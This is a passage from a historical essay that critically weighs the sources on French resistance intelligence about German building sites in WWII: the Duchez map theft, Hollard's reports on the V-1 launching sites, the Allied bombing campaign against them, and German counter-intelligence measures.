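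The magazine gives no source for this account, yet it reports Renault's private thoughts and whole conversations, and even describes the baby refusing his bottle as Germans passed on the jetty. The dates at least fall on the right days of the week. The voyage should be easier to check than the theft, because the Admiralty had to approve it and a naval crew carried it out.

### Where the accounts of the theft disagree

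Histomag'44 places the theft in the office of the OT's commander in Caen. AASSDN and Theatrum Belli place it in the *Kommandantur*, the German garrison headquarters, and add that the plans belonged to the Gestapo. Their wording is so similar that they probably share a source and should count as one account. No account offers proof, but the OT office is the most likely place, because the OT needed such a map for its work and the Gestapo did not. French people also used *Kommandantur* loosely for any German office, so the word could refer to the OT's.

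Duchez took the map more than three months before the failed raid on Dieppe of 19 August 1942, and it reached British waters two months before the raid. Some accounts say that London asked Centurie after Dieppe how to get through the Atlantic Wall. London may well have asked for more information then, but that request can't have prompted the theft. Duchez hardly needed a special request, since collecting information on German defences was already his job.

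The accounts also differ on what the map showed. AASSDN describes plans of the fortifications from Cherbourg to Honfleur, while others mention a map of the Cotentin peninsula. A single map of the longer stretch could not have included drawings of bunkers, although the popular phrase "the plans of the Atlantic Wall" suggests them. Cherbourg and Honfleur are about 135 kilometres apart in a straight line. At a scale of 1:50,000, the map would have been 2.7 metres wide, and a 20-metre bunker would have measured 0.4 millimetres on it. At 1:100,000, the map would have been 1.35 metres wide and the bunker 0.2 millimetres long. Such a map could mark the positions of batteries and strongpoints with symbols, but could not show the thickness of their walls.

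Some versions add further details to the map, including underwater obstacles, which are hard to believe of a map from May 1942. The Germans put most of the obstacles on the Normandy beaches in early 1944, on Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's orders. Hitler called for 15,000 bunkers along the western coasts only in August 1942. The 600 series of standard designs, which the OT used most on the Atlantic Wall, became available in November 1942, according to D-Day Overlord's *Typology of bunkers*. Duchez's map therefore showed an early stage of the defences, perhaps including some works that the Germans had planned but not begun.

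The claim that the map helped the Allies choose Normandy comes from Renault, who had risked his family's lives to deliver it. Allied planners chose Normandy in the summer of 1943, for reasons that included the range of fighter aircraft and the quality of the beaches. They may have had the map, by then a year old, among their many papers, but there is no evidence that it was decisive.

### Collier and the popular story

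English readers mostly know Duchez from *Ten Thousand Eyes*, Richard Collier's popular 1958 book about Centurie. The book shaped how people remember the network, but it is not enough to establish what happened in a Caen office sixteen years earlier. A French translation, *La guerre secrète du mur de l'Atlantique*, appeared in 1959, so later French accounts that agree with Collier may have borrowed from him.

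Reviewers did not press him on his evidence. The Spectator's *Myth in Concrete* (1958) complained of some padding at the beginning but accepted his largest claims, including General Walter Bedell Smith's statement that the invasion would have been impossible without the French networks, and that Eisenhower had valued resistance intelligence at fifteen divisions. The reviewer did not think this was exaggeration in the flush of victory. However, historians usually quote Eisenhower's figure as referring to the help that armed resisters gave the advancing armies, not to intelligence.

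Duchez died in August 1948, ten years before Collier's book, so he could not correct it. His widow described the theft on French radio in 1964. She had belonged to the network and survived deportation to Ravensbrück, so she is a far better source than a magazine, though she was speaking more than twenty years after the event. In 1970, at Renault's suggestion, the director Marcel Camus turned the story into a comedy in which a clumsy painter rolls up the map with his wallpaper by mistake. Millions of French people knew the film, and anyone who told the story after that had to compete with it.

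Even sober accounts can misdate events. The Normandy Victory Museum's *Jacket of a resistant* dates René Duclos's entry into Centurie to December 1940 or early 1941. Duclos sorted mail on trains and carried letters for the resistance. According to Theatrum Belli's chronology, Duchez's group did not become part of Centurie until 1942. A recruiter may well have approached Duclos that early, but for a local group not yet called Centurie.

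### What the archives might confirm

The best evidence would be a statement made before the story became famous, and the French state collected such statements. Chemins de mémoire's *1944-45 : Interrogating network agents des réseaux* describes how French military security questioned former agents after the Liberation. Each agent filled in a several-page questionnaire about his recruiter, his activities and the people he had worked with. Intelligence officers then interrogated him and compared his answers with files from London and Algiers. They were looking for impostors and for traitors who wanted to improve their reputations, since official recognition brought legal rights.

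The officers graded each person, from "full confidence" to "no confidence". About 7,000 files survive at the French Defence Historical Service, mostly on people the officers trusted. Max Petit, who then headed Renault's old network, filled in his questionnaire by hand on 10 January 1945. A statement from Duchez or Girard of that date would be better evidence than the later retellings, although even a trusted agent could misremember a date or overstate a map's importance.

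Duchez received the Resistance Medal with rosette in April 1946. The award is good evidence that the authorities accepted his record as a resister, but it doesn't show what was on the map. Histomag'44, AASSDN and Theatrum Belli cite neither a German report of the loss nor a receipt from London. The obvious place to look for a receipt is the papers of the Free French intelligence service. According to a research guide from Pôle Jean Moulin (2022), the French national archives in Pierrefitte-sur-Seine hold some of these papers.

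Calvados Tourisme's *Sur les pas des résistants du Calvados et de la Manche*, the notice of a talk in May 2024, says that authentic plans of the Atlantic Wall were found in an attic in Caen in 2017. The speaker, Ghislain Quétel, the son of a local resister, used them as evidence of the links between OCM-Centurie and London. The notice does not connect the plans with Duchez, and his map went to England, so the find suggests that the Caen resistance had more than one set.

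On this evidence, Duchez probably took a map from a German office in Caen in May 1942, and Renault probably carried it to England in June. The stories about the mirror and the wallpaper may be true, but they come from people close to Duchez and from popular retellings. The claim that the map showed all of Normandy's defences is almost certainly false.

### The Belgian coast

Conditions in Belgium favoured similar leaks. The Germans used Belgian firms and labour to fortify the whole coast, and Belgian networks sent a great deal of intelligence to London. Luc was an important network, and Clarence, which worked for Britain's MI6, was one of the most successful. Clarence reported on coastal defences throughout the war. Its leader, Walthère Dewé, had run a large spy network called La Dame Blanche during the First World War.

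Even so, there is no solid Belgian case like Brunet's, in which we know which contractor or worker copied which plan and which network received it. Clarence reported on the coast, but its reports may not have come from builders, because fishermen, railwaymen and people who lived near the dunes could also see the works. Belgian builders very likely did contribute, and a network's files may yet identify them.

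### A stolen plan and an eyewitness

A construction drawing was far more precise than a labourer's measurements. On a 1:50 drawing, one millimetre represents five centimetres, so an analyst could read off the thickness of a wall almost exactly. A labourer who paced out a 20-metre wall could easily be a metre out, and once the Germans had banked earth against a wall he could not measure it at all, though the drawing still showed it. A map such as Duchez's was useful instead for showing analysts where to look along a whole coast, which no labourer knew.

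If Brunet printed a plan while the Germans were still ordering the cement, London might also learn of a bunker months before there was anything to photograph. Because he travelled only once a fortnight, a print waited in Caen for a week on average, but this hardly mattered for a structure that took months to build. Duchez's map took six weeks to cross the Channel and was 25 months old on D-Day.

However, a plan recorded only what the Germans intended to build. They might change the design or move the site, and in Normandy in the winter of 1943 they ran out of cement. An analyst who relied on drawings alone would have counted bunkers that the Germans never built. A carpenter could not say much about the design, but he knew whether the bunker had a roof. He was also a check on deception, because the Germans could leak a false plan more easily than they could build a false bunker.

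A missing document might also warn the Germans. In one account of the Duchez affair, MI6 feared that the map would be useless because the Germans would alter the defences once they noticed it was missing. Histomag'44 reports that by the end of May they still did not seem to have noticed. If other offices had the same map, losing one copy would not have interrupted the work, and an officer who had mislaid a secret map had good reason to keep quiet. Moving a finished battery would in any case have been a huge job. Brunet's method avoided the problem because the Germans got their original back.

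Taking a document carried risks that memorising information did not. A labourer with no papers on him could deny any involvement, at least until he made a drawing, but Brunet had to carry his evidence across Paris every fortnight. A document could also lead investigators back to its source even if nobody caught the courier. The sketch that brought Major Kretschmann to Caen was dated 1 October, and he arrived on the 10th. Very few people, among them the printer, could have handled so new a drawing.

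## The V-1 launching sites in northern France

In the second half of 1943, a small French network gathered information about the launching sites for the V-1 flying bomb by looking round building sites and copying construction drawings. Its leader, Michel Hollard, was an engineer in his mid-forties who worked for a maker of car engines that ran on wood gas, which was made from charcoal. The charcoal came from eastern France, so he could get permits to travel near the Swiss border. The Independent's *Obituary* of Hollard, by the historian M. R. D. Foot, recounts his first visit to the British legation in Berne in 1941. The military attaché wanted nothing to do with spies and sent him away. Hollard then named English friends who could vouch for him, and a month later the British took him on.

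Hollard's network, later known as Agir ("to act"), had no radio and no links with other resistance groups. He carried its reports across the border himself, about once every three weeks. Many of his informants were railwaymen, who knew what the Germans were moving and where it was going.

### A list, a wheelbarrow and a string

Lichfield's *The man who saved London* (2003) gives the best-known version of what happened next. It draws on *Agent Extraordinary* (1960) by the British journalist George Martelli. Hollard had talked to Martelli at length in the late 1950s, so the evidence for the disguises and the string is mostly Hollard's memory some fifteen years later.

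In the summer of 1943 a railway engineer in Rouen named Daudemard reported that unusually complicated building works had appeared across Upper Normandy. Accounts usually date his report to July, but according to Zaloga, in *V-1 Flying Bomb*, the Germans started on the sites only in August. Daudemard may have noticed surveyors or roadworks before then, or he may have misremembered the month.

Hollard went to Rouen dressed as a Protestant pastor. He told a local official that he was worried about the moral welfare of the conscripted workers, and showed him a briefcase full of tracts with titles such as "Christian Marriage". The official gave him a list of the building sites. The detail about the tracts may have been embellished in later accounts, but the list is plausible, because the Germans were using French labour and some French office had to know where to send it.

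Hollard then changed into labourer's clothes and wheeled a barrow of bricks into a site at Auffay, a village north of Rouen. Near the edge he found a broad concrete strip and a blue string that ran into the distance. He noted the direction, and back in Paris he worked out that both pointed at London.

### What the string could prove

Auffay is about 217 km from London, which lies roughly 23 degrees west of north from there. If Hollard's measurement was wrong by an angle *e*, his line missed the centre of London by

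217 × tan *e* kilometres.

An error of 1° gives a miss of about 4 km, and an error of 5° gives one of about 19 km.

Measuring the direction to within a degree took some care. Over a concrete strip 30 feet long, an error of one degree shifts the far end by only 16 centimetres. The string was longer, so it showed the direction more accurately. If Hollard used a compass, he also had to correct for the difference between magnetic and true north, which was about eight degrees in northern France at the time. Without that correction, his line would have been off by about 30 km and passed outside the city.

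If London's built-up area was 40 km across, it spanned between ten and eleven degrees of the horizon at Auffay. A string laid at random would have pointed at London, in one direction or the other, about one time in seventeen. The alignment is therefore suspicious but not conclusive, since a builder might have lined up the strip with a road or a slope.

The string also could not show how far a weapon would fly. Hollard's line crossed the English coast near Eastbourne, continued beyond London and passed close to Nottingham, about 390 km from Auffay.

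A second site, at Bois Carré, made the case much stronger. This wood, about ten miles north-east of Abbeville, is some 211 km from London, and the direction to London from there is about 22 degrees further west than from Auffay. If the ramps at both places pointed at London, their lines crossed there. An error of one degree in each bearing would move the crossing point by at most about 20 km. Builders following roads or slopes would not have produced lines that met over one city. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, British intelligence reached its conclusion in this way, from the alignment of all the sites in the Pas-de-Calais. The sites on the Cherbourg peninsula pointed at Bristol.

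None of this showed what would come off the ramps, or when. For that London needed to know what the buildings were for.

### The drawings from Bois Carré

The British intelligence officer in Berne showed little interest in the building works, but his superiors in London told Hollard to put all his energy into investigating them. In September Hollard reported six sites, including Auffay and Bois Carré. He also arranged for one of his agents, André Comps, to get a job as a site draughtsman.

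According to Lichfield, Comps's German boss left a master plan in his overcoat pocket, and Comps copied it while the boss was in the latrine with the morning newspaper. The Independent reports only that a friend of Hollard's copied all the working drawings. The drawings are better evidence than the latrine story, and two of them appeared in print in 1978. One was a sketch of the whole site, which the network called "Yvrench B2" in case the Germans found it. Yvrench was the nearest village, B stood for *bois* (wood), and 2 stood for *carré*, which means both "square" and "squared".

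Comps may not have worked at Bois Carré itself. One account puts him at Bonnetot, near Auffay, where he had the Bois Carré drawings. His location makes little difference, because the Germans used the same buildings at every site of this type. One set of drawings therefore covered all the sites, as with the standard bunkers.

The other published drawing showed the building where crews adjusted each bomb's compass. According to Livesey's *Wasserwerk Siracourt*, a study of the V-1 bunkers, the adjustment took twenty to thirty minutes in a building free of iron and steel, and the crew hit the bomb's metal skin with wooden mallets to line up its magnetism. A labourer might have wondered why one building had no steel rods, and an engineer who saw the plan could guess that the weapon steered by compass. The building faced the same way as the ramp, so analysts could use it as a second check on the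 ramp's direction.

Shortly afterwards, railwaymen at Auffay told Hollard about packing cases in the station's goods shed. He got into the shed and measured the parts of a V-1. In some accounts, the bomb was under a tarpaulin at a local sugar factory. The Independent records that R. V. Jones, the scientific adviser to the British secret services, found this information priceless. The date is a little surprising, since the V-1 did not reach quantity production until March 1944 and the Germans had no stocks in France that winter. A few early bombs could still have gone to Auffay for trials or training.

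### Which came first, the report or the photographs?

Sources differ on the dates of the agent's report on Bois Carré and the photographs that followed. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* dates the site's discovery by reconnaissance aircraft to 24 October 1943. Other histories usually date the report to 28 October and the photographs to 3 November. *Operation Crossbow*, a guide from Britain's National Collection of Aerial Photography, puts the arrival of an agent's message at the beginning of November.

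The report on Bois Carré probably dates from 28 October and the photographs from 3 November. These dates fit *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, which places the report towards the end of October and the photographs a few days later. The photographs cannot date from 24 October if the aircraft went to check a report of the 28th, though that date may belong to an earlier flight. Aircraft had photographed similar, less finished sites as early as September, and nobody had understood what they were. The American history also counts one site as verified by 1 November, which would be two days too early, but this may be a round date. In all three accounts, the aircraft was following up a report from the ground.

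The message in NCAP's account, in which an agent reported that the Germans were employing a French construction firm on eight sites, may be a different one. A labourer or draughtsman at one site would hardly have known that, but the firm's owner, clerks and drivers would. If there were two messages, London learned about the V-1 sites from someone who knew where the firm was working as well as from a drawing office.

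Comps's drawings reached London in November, according to Lichfield, so they probably arrived after the first photographs. The aircraft flew to Bois Carré because of a written description, and the drawings then helped to explain the photographs.

The photographs showed a concrete platform pointing at London, several rectangular buildings, and three long storage buildings shaped like skis, so the interpreters called these places ski sites. Once they knew the pattern, they rechecked old photographs and studied some new ones, and soon had identified 29 sites. Agents supplied approximate locations for another 70 to 80. From 4 December, aircraft photographed all of northern France within about 140 miles of London or Portsmouth at a scale of 1:18,000. At that scale, a ski building nearly 300 feet long measures about five millimetres on the print and is easy to recognise.

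| Date | Ski sites identified |
|---|---|
| 1 November 1943 | 1 |
| 12 November | 21 |
| 24 November | 38 |
| About 10 December | 64 |
| Third week of December | 75 |
| End of December | 88 |
| Late January 1944 | 96 |

The figures up to 75 come from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Air Marshal Sir Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, gave the figure of 88 in his official despatch (*The London Gazette*, 1948). The last figure is Zaloga's.

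The Germans had planned and surveyed 150 ski sites. They began 96, got 74 of those more than half built, and finished 22. Interpreters eventually found all 96, but agents were less exact. Hill wrote that at the end of December the British suspected 50 sites besides the 88, which would make 138, far more than the Germans began. Some of the extra sites may have been fields where surveyors had put in pegs, and others must have been duplicates or mistakes. The agents' reports were most useful for deciding where pilots should fly.

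Proof that the ski sites were for flying bombs came from the Baltic, where the British had been following a German signals unit that tracked test flights. Aerial photographs taken on 28 November showed buildings like those at Bois Carré at the German training ground there, and a small aircraft on a ramp at nearby Peenemünde.

### Bombing the ski sites

The Allies began bombing the ski sites on 5 December. NCAP describes a points system in which a site went on the target list when it was 70 per cent built. In the first month the Allies aimed 3,216 tons of bombs at 52 sites. The British believed the bombing had destroyed or seriously damaged 21 of them, but captured German records showed that it had destroyed seven.

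Later estimates were much closer. By 10 June 1944 Allied analysts thought 83 of the 96 sites had suffered Category A damage, enough to put a site out of use for several months. The war diary of the German V-1 regiment, which Zaloga cites, listed 24 sites as destroyed and 58 as seriously damaged by the middle of May, or 82 in all. Hill wrote in The London Gazette that from the end of April the Germans never had more than ten ski sites fit to fire.

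In these attacks, American B-17 heavy bombers dropped an average of 195 tons of bombs for each case of Category A damage, and B-24s dropped about 401 tons. The Mosquito, a fast, light British aircraft, needed about 40 tons.

The Americans looked for a more efficient way to attack the ski sites by building replicas to test weapons on. In December a courier took sketches of a site from England to Washington. On 25 January General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, telephoned the commander of the proving ground at Eglin Field in Florida, asked for replicas within days and warned him that they would take "a hell of a lot of concrete". Thousands of workers built them in twelve-hour shifts, and pilots then attacked them with every suitable weapon. Fighters flying as low as possible did best. In a trial in France in early May, four P-47 fighters attacked one ski site each with a pair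 of 1,000-pound bombs. Three of the four put their site out of use, and no fighter was lost. In the second half of April, heavy bombers had used 1,947 tons of bombs per site to do similar damage.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces for the invasion, kept using mostly bombers because he thought the German guns were too dangerous for fighters. Some of the British also distrusted the Florida tests because they believed the replicas were stronger than the real buildings. Draughtsmen and steel fixers in France knew how strong the real buildings were.

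### Who built the modified sites?

In December 1943 General Erich Heinemann took command of the new German corps in charge of both V-weapons, and he soon toured the launching sites. He thought the ski sites needlessly elaborate and much too easy to recognise from the air. Their builders had used French labour and sometimes French contractors, so every site was, in the words of *The Flying Bomb*, "swarming with potential spies".

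At the end of the month Heinemann decided to replace the ski sites with a new type, which the Allies called modified sites. Each had a concrete base for the launching ramp, a floor for the compass building, a small garage and a stretch of strengthened road. The Germans used existing farm buildings for much of the rest and bolted on the steel ramp only when the attack was near. By Zaloga's figures, a modified site took eight days to build, compared with eight weeks for a ski site.

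The Germans kept French builders away from the new sites. According to Zaloga, Heinemann's conference decided that German engineer battalions would build them without any French firms, which agrees with Heinemann's complaint about spies. *V-1 Launch Sites* (2015), a blog post, identifies the units as a Luftwaffe construction battalion and two army engineer staffs, one for the Pas-de-Calais and one for Normandy. It adds that they had too few soldiers and used convicts for much of the construction, assuming that they could limit the prisoners' contact with the outside. The post gives no source and does not specify whether any of the convicts were French. Its claim about convict labour is plausible but needs better evidence. The ban on French firms is well supported, and a complete ban on French workers is likely but not proven.

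French crews went on working at the ski sites as a decoy. Zaloga writes that the Germans planned to have them finish the sites and make modest repairs after air raids. *The Flying Bomb* reports that the Germans withdrew the French labourers stealthily, so that the sites would still seem important. The two accounts are compatible if the Germans reduced the crews gradually. In April the Allies could still see large numbers of men repairing bomb damage.

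### Did keeping the French out work?

Comparing the ski sites with the later modified sites comes close to an experiment on how much French builders mattered as a source. The Germans built both for the same weapon in the same region, a few months apart, but used French builders only for the ski sites.

| | Ski sites | Modified sites |
|---|---|---|
| Building began | August 1943 | Between January and March 1944 |
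| First reports from the ground | Summer 1943 | February 1944 |
| Detailed description by an agent | Late October 1943 | None known |
| First photograph that interpreters recognised | About 3 November 1943 | 26 or 27 April 1944 |
| Sites identified after that | 64 in about five weeks | 66 in under seven weeks |

Reports continued after the Germans excluded French workers. In February agents told London that a new type of launching site had appeared. After the war the Germans told the British that building had begun only in March, so the agents may have been ahead of the official German chronology. But their reports were vague, and the official histories mention no plan or close description of a modified site from anyone who had worked on one. Local people could see soldiers pouring concrete beside a farm, but they could not copy drawings that never left German units.

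Two to three months passed between the first reports and the first photograph in which anyone recognised a site. This was no longer than for the ski sites, which is surprising if the new labour policy made a big difference. However, the interpreters had far more experience by 1944 and knew that the Germans were building for the V-1, so they should have been quicker.

Other things had changed besides the labour. Without the ski buildings, there was very little to see on a photograph, since a 30-foot concrete platform measures half a millimetre at 1:18,000. NCAP's *Operation Crossbow* explains that before D-Day most reconnaissance aircraft were photographing targets for the invasion, so the interpreters had to search for modified sites on old photographs. On 5 February 1944, the Germans arrested Hollard and several of his agents at a café in Paris. He led the network that had done so much work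 on the ski sites, and the British noticed the modified sites that same month. His arrest may explain the missing description of a modified site as much as the absence of French draughtsmen does.

The speed of construction probably mattered too. A ski site took eight weeks to build, long enough for Hollard to make two or three journeys to Switzerland. The Germans could start and finish a modified site between one journey and the next, so nobody could report on it before it was finished.

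By 12 June the Allies had identified 66 modified sites. NCAP gives 156, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since both official histories and Hill's despatch give 66 and the Germans had planned only about 150. By D-Day, 70 to 80 sites between the Pas-de-Calais and the Seine were virtually ready, as were others near Cherbourg. The Allies therefore knew about most, but not all, of the modified sites before the first V-1 was fired.

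The Allies did little with what they knew about the modified sites. Typhoon fighter-bombers attacked one on 27 May, found it hard to locate and did little damage, and nobody tried again before the V-1 attacks began. The sites were small, the invasion was days away, and a member of Leigh-Mallory's staff replied to one warning that his headquarters attached "little importance to the new sites". Hill thought there was also a psychological reason. He wrote in The London Gazette that the success against the ski sites must have been a great relief to the officers directing the bombing, and that it was only human for this to make them slow to recognise a new threat.

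On 11 June the Air Staff reported that the modified sites would probably not be usable on any appreciable scale for some weeks. New photographs the same day showed rails on the ramps at four of the nine sites that aircraft had managed to visit. Early on 13 June the Germans launched ten V-1s, of which four reached England. They resumed on the evening of 15 June and, according to *The Flying Bomb*, had launched 244 at London from 55 modified sites by noon the next day.

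### Bombs on abandoned sites

After early January the Germans continued work on the ski sites only as a decoy. But between 1 January and 12 June the Allies dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on them, more than six times the December tonnage. Roughly 86 per cent of the bombs aimed at ski sites therefore fell after Heinemann had decided not to use the sites.

The bombing peaked just before the invasion. In March 1944 the Allies flew 2,800 sorties and dropped 4,150 tons against all V-weapon targets. In April these figures rose to 4,150 sorties and 7,500 tons. On 18 April the British War Cabinet asked for heavier attacks on the ski sites and large sites. General Eisenhower went further and temporarily gave V-weapon targets priority over all other air operations, including the bombing of German industry. Arnold's headquarters in Washington complained that the diversion "may well make the difference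 between success and failure" in preparing for the invasion. The landings succeeded despite the diversion, but the bombers could have attacked railways or aircraft factories in April instead. Zaloga estimates that V-weapon targets of all kinds took up about 14 per cent of Allied heavy bomber missions in the year from August 1943.

The Allies lost 154 aircraft in the campaign from December to 12 June, and 771 airmen died. Livesey attributes these losses to "totally unnecessary raids" against the V-1 bunkers, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives them as the losses on all V-weapon targets, including the ski sites that the Germans were still planning to use in December. The regimental diary is stronger evidence for Livesey's view. It records a decision at a meeting on 12 November 1943 to stop serious work on the bunkers. The Germans then kept a skeleton crew at Siracourt to attract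 bombs.

The bombing also harmed French civilians. The village of Siracourt had to be completely rebuilt after the war. The military history website Weapons and Warfare criticizes histories of the V-weapons for generally ignoring how the bombing affected the French.

The later raids had some value. *The Flying Bomb* suggests that Heinemann might have gone back to the ski sites if the Allies had left them alone. Bombing also kept the Germans from having two sets of ramps in June. But the Allies could probably have achieved most of this with far fewer bombs, especially if they had known that the workmen repairing the craters were a decoy.

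### "The man who saved London"

In his introduction to Martelli's book, Lieutenant-General Sir Brian Horrocks, a British corps commander in the war, called Hollard "literally the man who saved London". Lichfield repeats this with approval and says Hollard's sketches saved the city from destruction and changed the course of the war.

London had several other sources. In June 1943 one of them reported an "air mine with wings", launched by catapult. A detailed report of 12 August distinguished this weapon from the V-2 rocket. Later that month a French interpreter, Jeannie Rousseau, named the commander of the V-1 regiment and reported that he was to have 108 catapults. Also in August, the Danish resistance sent evidence from a V-1 that had crashed on the island of Bornholm. Hollard's admirers credit Agir with surveying 104 sites in France. The Germans began 96 ski sites and the Allies found eight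 supply depots, which also adds up to 104, so the figure looks more like a total for all sources than the work of one network.

The Allies would probably have identified the ski sites from photographs anyway. The interpreters already had pictures of the sites from September, and on 28 November they got photographs of similar buildings on the Baltic. They could have connected the two in December without an agent's description of Bois Carré. On that assumption, the report from Bois Carré gained the Allies about a month. That month was useful because the Germans were building fast, and only 22 of the sites were ever completed.

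But the V-1 itself was not ready. The Germans had hoped to open fire in December or January, but by then they had neither the bombs nor enough launching equipment. In December, Heinemann thought the V-1 might be ready in May or June, and it was. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Allied bombing had "probably delayed the beginning of launching by 3 to 4 months". Zaloga puts the delay at six months, but he also says production ran about six months late for reasons that had little to do with the launching sites. If he is right about production, the Survey's lower figure is more credible, and even that may be too high.

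Forecasts of a much heavier bombardment should also be used with some care. NCAP contrasts a planned 2,000 flying bombs a day from the ski sites with a maximum of 300 from the modified sites. The 2,000 seems to come from an Allied estimate that each site could store 20 bombs, or 1,920 across 96 sites. To fire that many every day, the Germans would have had to restock every site overnight. They made 6,676 V-1s in the first half of 1944, enough for little more than three days at that rate.

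The Allied bombing that followed Hollard's reports reduced the danger by forcing the Germans to give up sites with their own stores and workshops for simpler ones that had to bring in each bomb from a distant depot. Hollard and Comps helped make this possible. Comps, a French draughtsman, could do his part only because the Germans had hired him. In the obituary, Foot claimed less for Hollard than Horrocks had, writing that Hollard "helped to save London from the worst" of the bombardment.

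## How the Germans tried to keep building sites secret

The Germans could keep French firms away from the modified V-1 sites because those sites needed little building. A coastal battery or a U-boat shelter needed a large workforce for months, which the OT could not supply without foreigners. On ordinary sites, German security officers therefore had to keep secrets from the OT's own foreign workers.

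### Passes and files

*Oberbauleitung* (OBL) was the name for both the OT's basic construction sector and the headquarters that ran it. According to the Allied intelligence handbook on the OT, an SS liaison office at OBL Cherbourg handled counter-intelligence and site passes and kept a file on every OT member.

Files let the office compare workers' names with lists of suspects, and passes let guards at the gate turn away anyone who had no job on the site. Neither was much use against a man whom a network had sent to get a real job. D-Day Overlord notes that resistance members found work with the OT. They had genuine passes, and those who had never been in trouble also had clean files.

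The Military Intelligence Service Center's *CI-FIR No 51* describes a similar problem. It is an American report on the postwar interrogation of Lieutenant Colonel Friedrich Dernbach, a counter-espionage officer who hunted Allied networks in Brittany, Anjou and western Normandy from 1940 to 1943. In 1941 his men helped to break a network in Paris. When the Germans arrested a member who had a connection with the German armaments administration, they found permits to enter factories that made secret equipment. The interrogators considered Dernbach reliable, although he had forgotten many agents' names and they could not reach his colleagues to check his story.

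Even with a good system of files, investigators would have suspected many innocent men. Suppose that 15 of 15,000 workers are informers, and that a check of the files picks out 80 per cent of them but also 2 per cent of everyone else. The check will flag 12 informers and about 300 innocent workers, so about one suspect in 26 is guilty. An office that dismissed all the suspects would lose about 312 men and still have three informers on the site. Files were more useful after a leak, when investigators already knew which drawing or building to ask about and could list the people who had worked on it.

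Checking passes also took time. If 2,000 men arrive together and ten guards each need ten seconds per pass, the last man gets in after 33 minutes and the average man waits about 17. The site loses about 560 hours of work, or 56 ten-hour shifts. If the guards also searched every man for a minute on his way out, they might find a drawing but not a memorised measurement, and the last man would get home more than three hours late.

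### Too few guards

The OT had its own guard force, the *Schutzkommando*. The rules required one guard for every 20 workers in a convoy, or one for every 10 whom the Germans thought untrustworthy. Only about a third of the required guards existed, and many of them were unfit Germans or local collaborators.

An officer moving 1,000 workers might consider 200 of them untrustworthy. He should have 20 guards for those 200 and 40 for the rest, but he might get only 20 in all. He could then guard the 200 properly and leave the other 800 unguarded, or spread his men evenly so that each guard watched 50 workers. Convoy guards did not watch the local tradesmen, who went home on their own and supplied much of the information that historians can trace.

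Guards could stop workers from escaping, but not from noticing details such as the thickness of a roof. Unlike many German guards, French collaborators understood what French workers were saying. But they also had neighbours and relatives in the district, and as an Allied landing came closer, they might have wanted friends on the Allied side.

### Keeping workers and information apart

The Germans often put workers of different nationalities in separate huts and gangs. This made it harder for a Soviet prisoner to pass a message to a French carpenter, or for the carpenter to learn what the prisoner had seen elsewhere on the site. However, many jobs needed both Soviet and French workers. One OT transport unit at St Nazaire, a port with a large U-boat base, had 118 Germans, 380 Frenchmen and 265 Russians, so only about 15 per cent of its men were German.

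Even if all 118 Germans had stopped work to accompany one foreigner each, 527 foreigners would still have been unaccompanied. Some of these men presumably loaded lorries or repaired engines, where one foreman could watch several at once. The drivers were harder to supervise because they had to go where the materials were.

Compartmentation means dividing work so that each person learns only the part he needs, and it required no extra guards. Hitler ordered it throughout the German armed forces and civil administration in January 1940. Under his order, a person could learn about a secret matter only if his duties required it, and then only as much as he needed and no earlier than he needed it.

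The Organisation Todt (OT) could hide a building's purpose, as at Watten, more easily than its shape, because the workers needed to know the layout to build it. A carpenter could work without knowing what a bunker was for, but he had to know where the doorways went. If the electrician's drawing did not reach him, he might leave no hole for the cables, and somebody would have to cut one through two metres of concrete.

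### Informers, runaways and punishment

An informer in a work gang cost less than a guard. Workers who suspected an informer among them might keep quiet even if there was none.

Good informers were hard to find, as Dernbach's experience shows. His service got rid of several for drinking and one for stupidity. It gave another man money to set up a fruit-importing business in Marseille as cover for a German detachment, but he spent it on himself. A Breton nationalist demanded 100,000 francs a month to recruit a network of agents, but within a month the Germans discovered he was recruiting nobody and keeping the money. Dernbach used these informers to find Allied networks rather than to listen to construction workers, but the OT probably had no better candidates in its barracks.

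Some informers also changed sides. Froment, a French intelligence organiser, won over several who worked for German naval intelligence at Brest. One of them, Hélène Muratore, had access to secret files on German agents' missions, and her information led to the arrest of six agents in the unoccupied zone.

The Germans pursued runaway workers mainly to get their labour back, but a man who had left a site was also a security risk, because he could describe what he had seen there and no longer had a job to lose. German military police and French gendarmes might look for him at his parents' house, so he had good reason to hide elsewhere. Each search took policemen away from other work, and his knowledge of the site was going out of date while they looked for him.

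Workers could lose pay for absence, be sent to a punishment camp for running away, or be put to death for spying. Under Hitler's "Night and Fog" decree of December 1941, the Germans could also take a suspect to Germany and tell his family nothing. Hitler meant the uncertainty to frighten people more than a prison sentence would.

In Dernbach's region, the SS security service (SD) took over the power of arrest in June 1942 and sent 1,200 suspects to Germany under the decree. Dernbach complained that this often ruined his investigations. When the SD arrested someone he was watching, he could no longer trace the rest of the network. Any double agent connected with the prisoner also became useless, because the prisoner's silence made the Allies suspicious of everyone involved. The arrests may still have frightened some workers into keeping quiet, but they also kept the Germans from identifying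 those who were passing on information.

### Hunting networks instead of watching workers

German military intelligence, the Abwehr, had separate sections for the security of army, navy and air force installations, and another for war factories. MI5's *German Intelligence Service (WWII), Vol. 1* (1944), a manual for Allied counter-intelligence officers, describes the Germans as systematic and efficient at this kind of protection. But MI5 thought no security service could exercise "more than a nominal control" over the hostile inhabitants of a dozen occupied countries. The Abwehr increasingly relied instead on penetrating Allied networks, which was the job of its section III F.

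MI5 describes a typical case from 1942. The Abwehr got an agent into an Allied network in France, or won over one of its members, and left the network alone for months. It then arrested nearly everyone at once, and only two or three minor members escaped. The Germans used the captured radio to convince London that the group was still working. They also offered to pass on messages for a second network that had lost its own connection, and so learned who led it.

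This method suited a coast full of building sites. A worker's observations did the Germans no harm until they reached London. By breaking one network, III F could cut off its sources on a dozen sites without identifying them or posting extra guards. The method also needed few people. Dernbach, who headed III F at Angers, had about 35 staff over two and a half years, including drivers and clerks, and some of them soon left as unsuitable.

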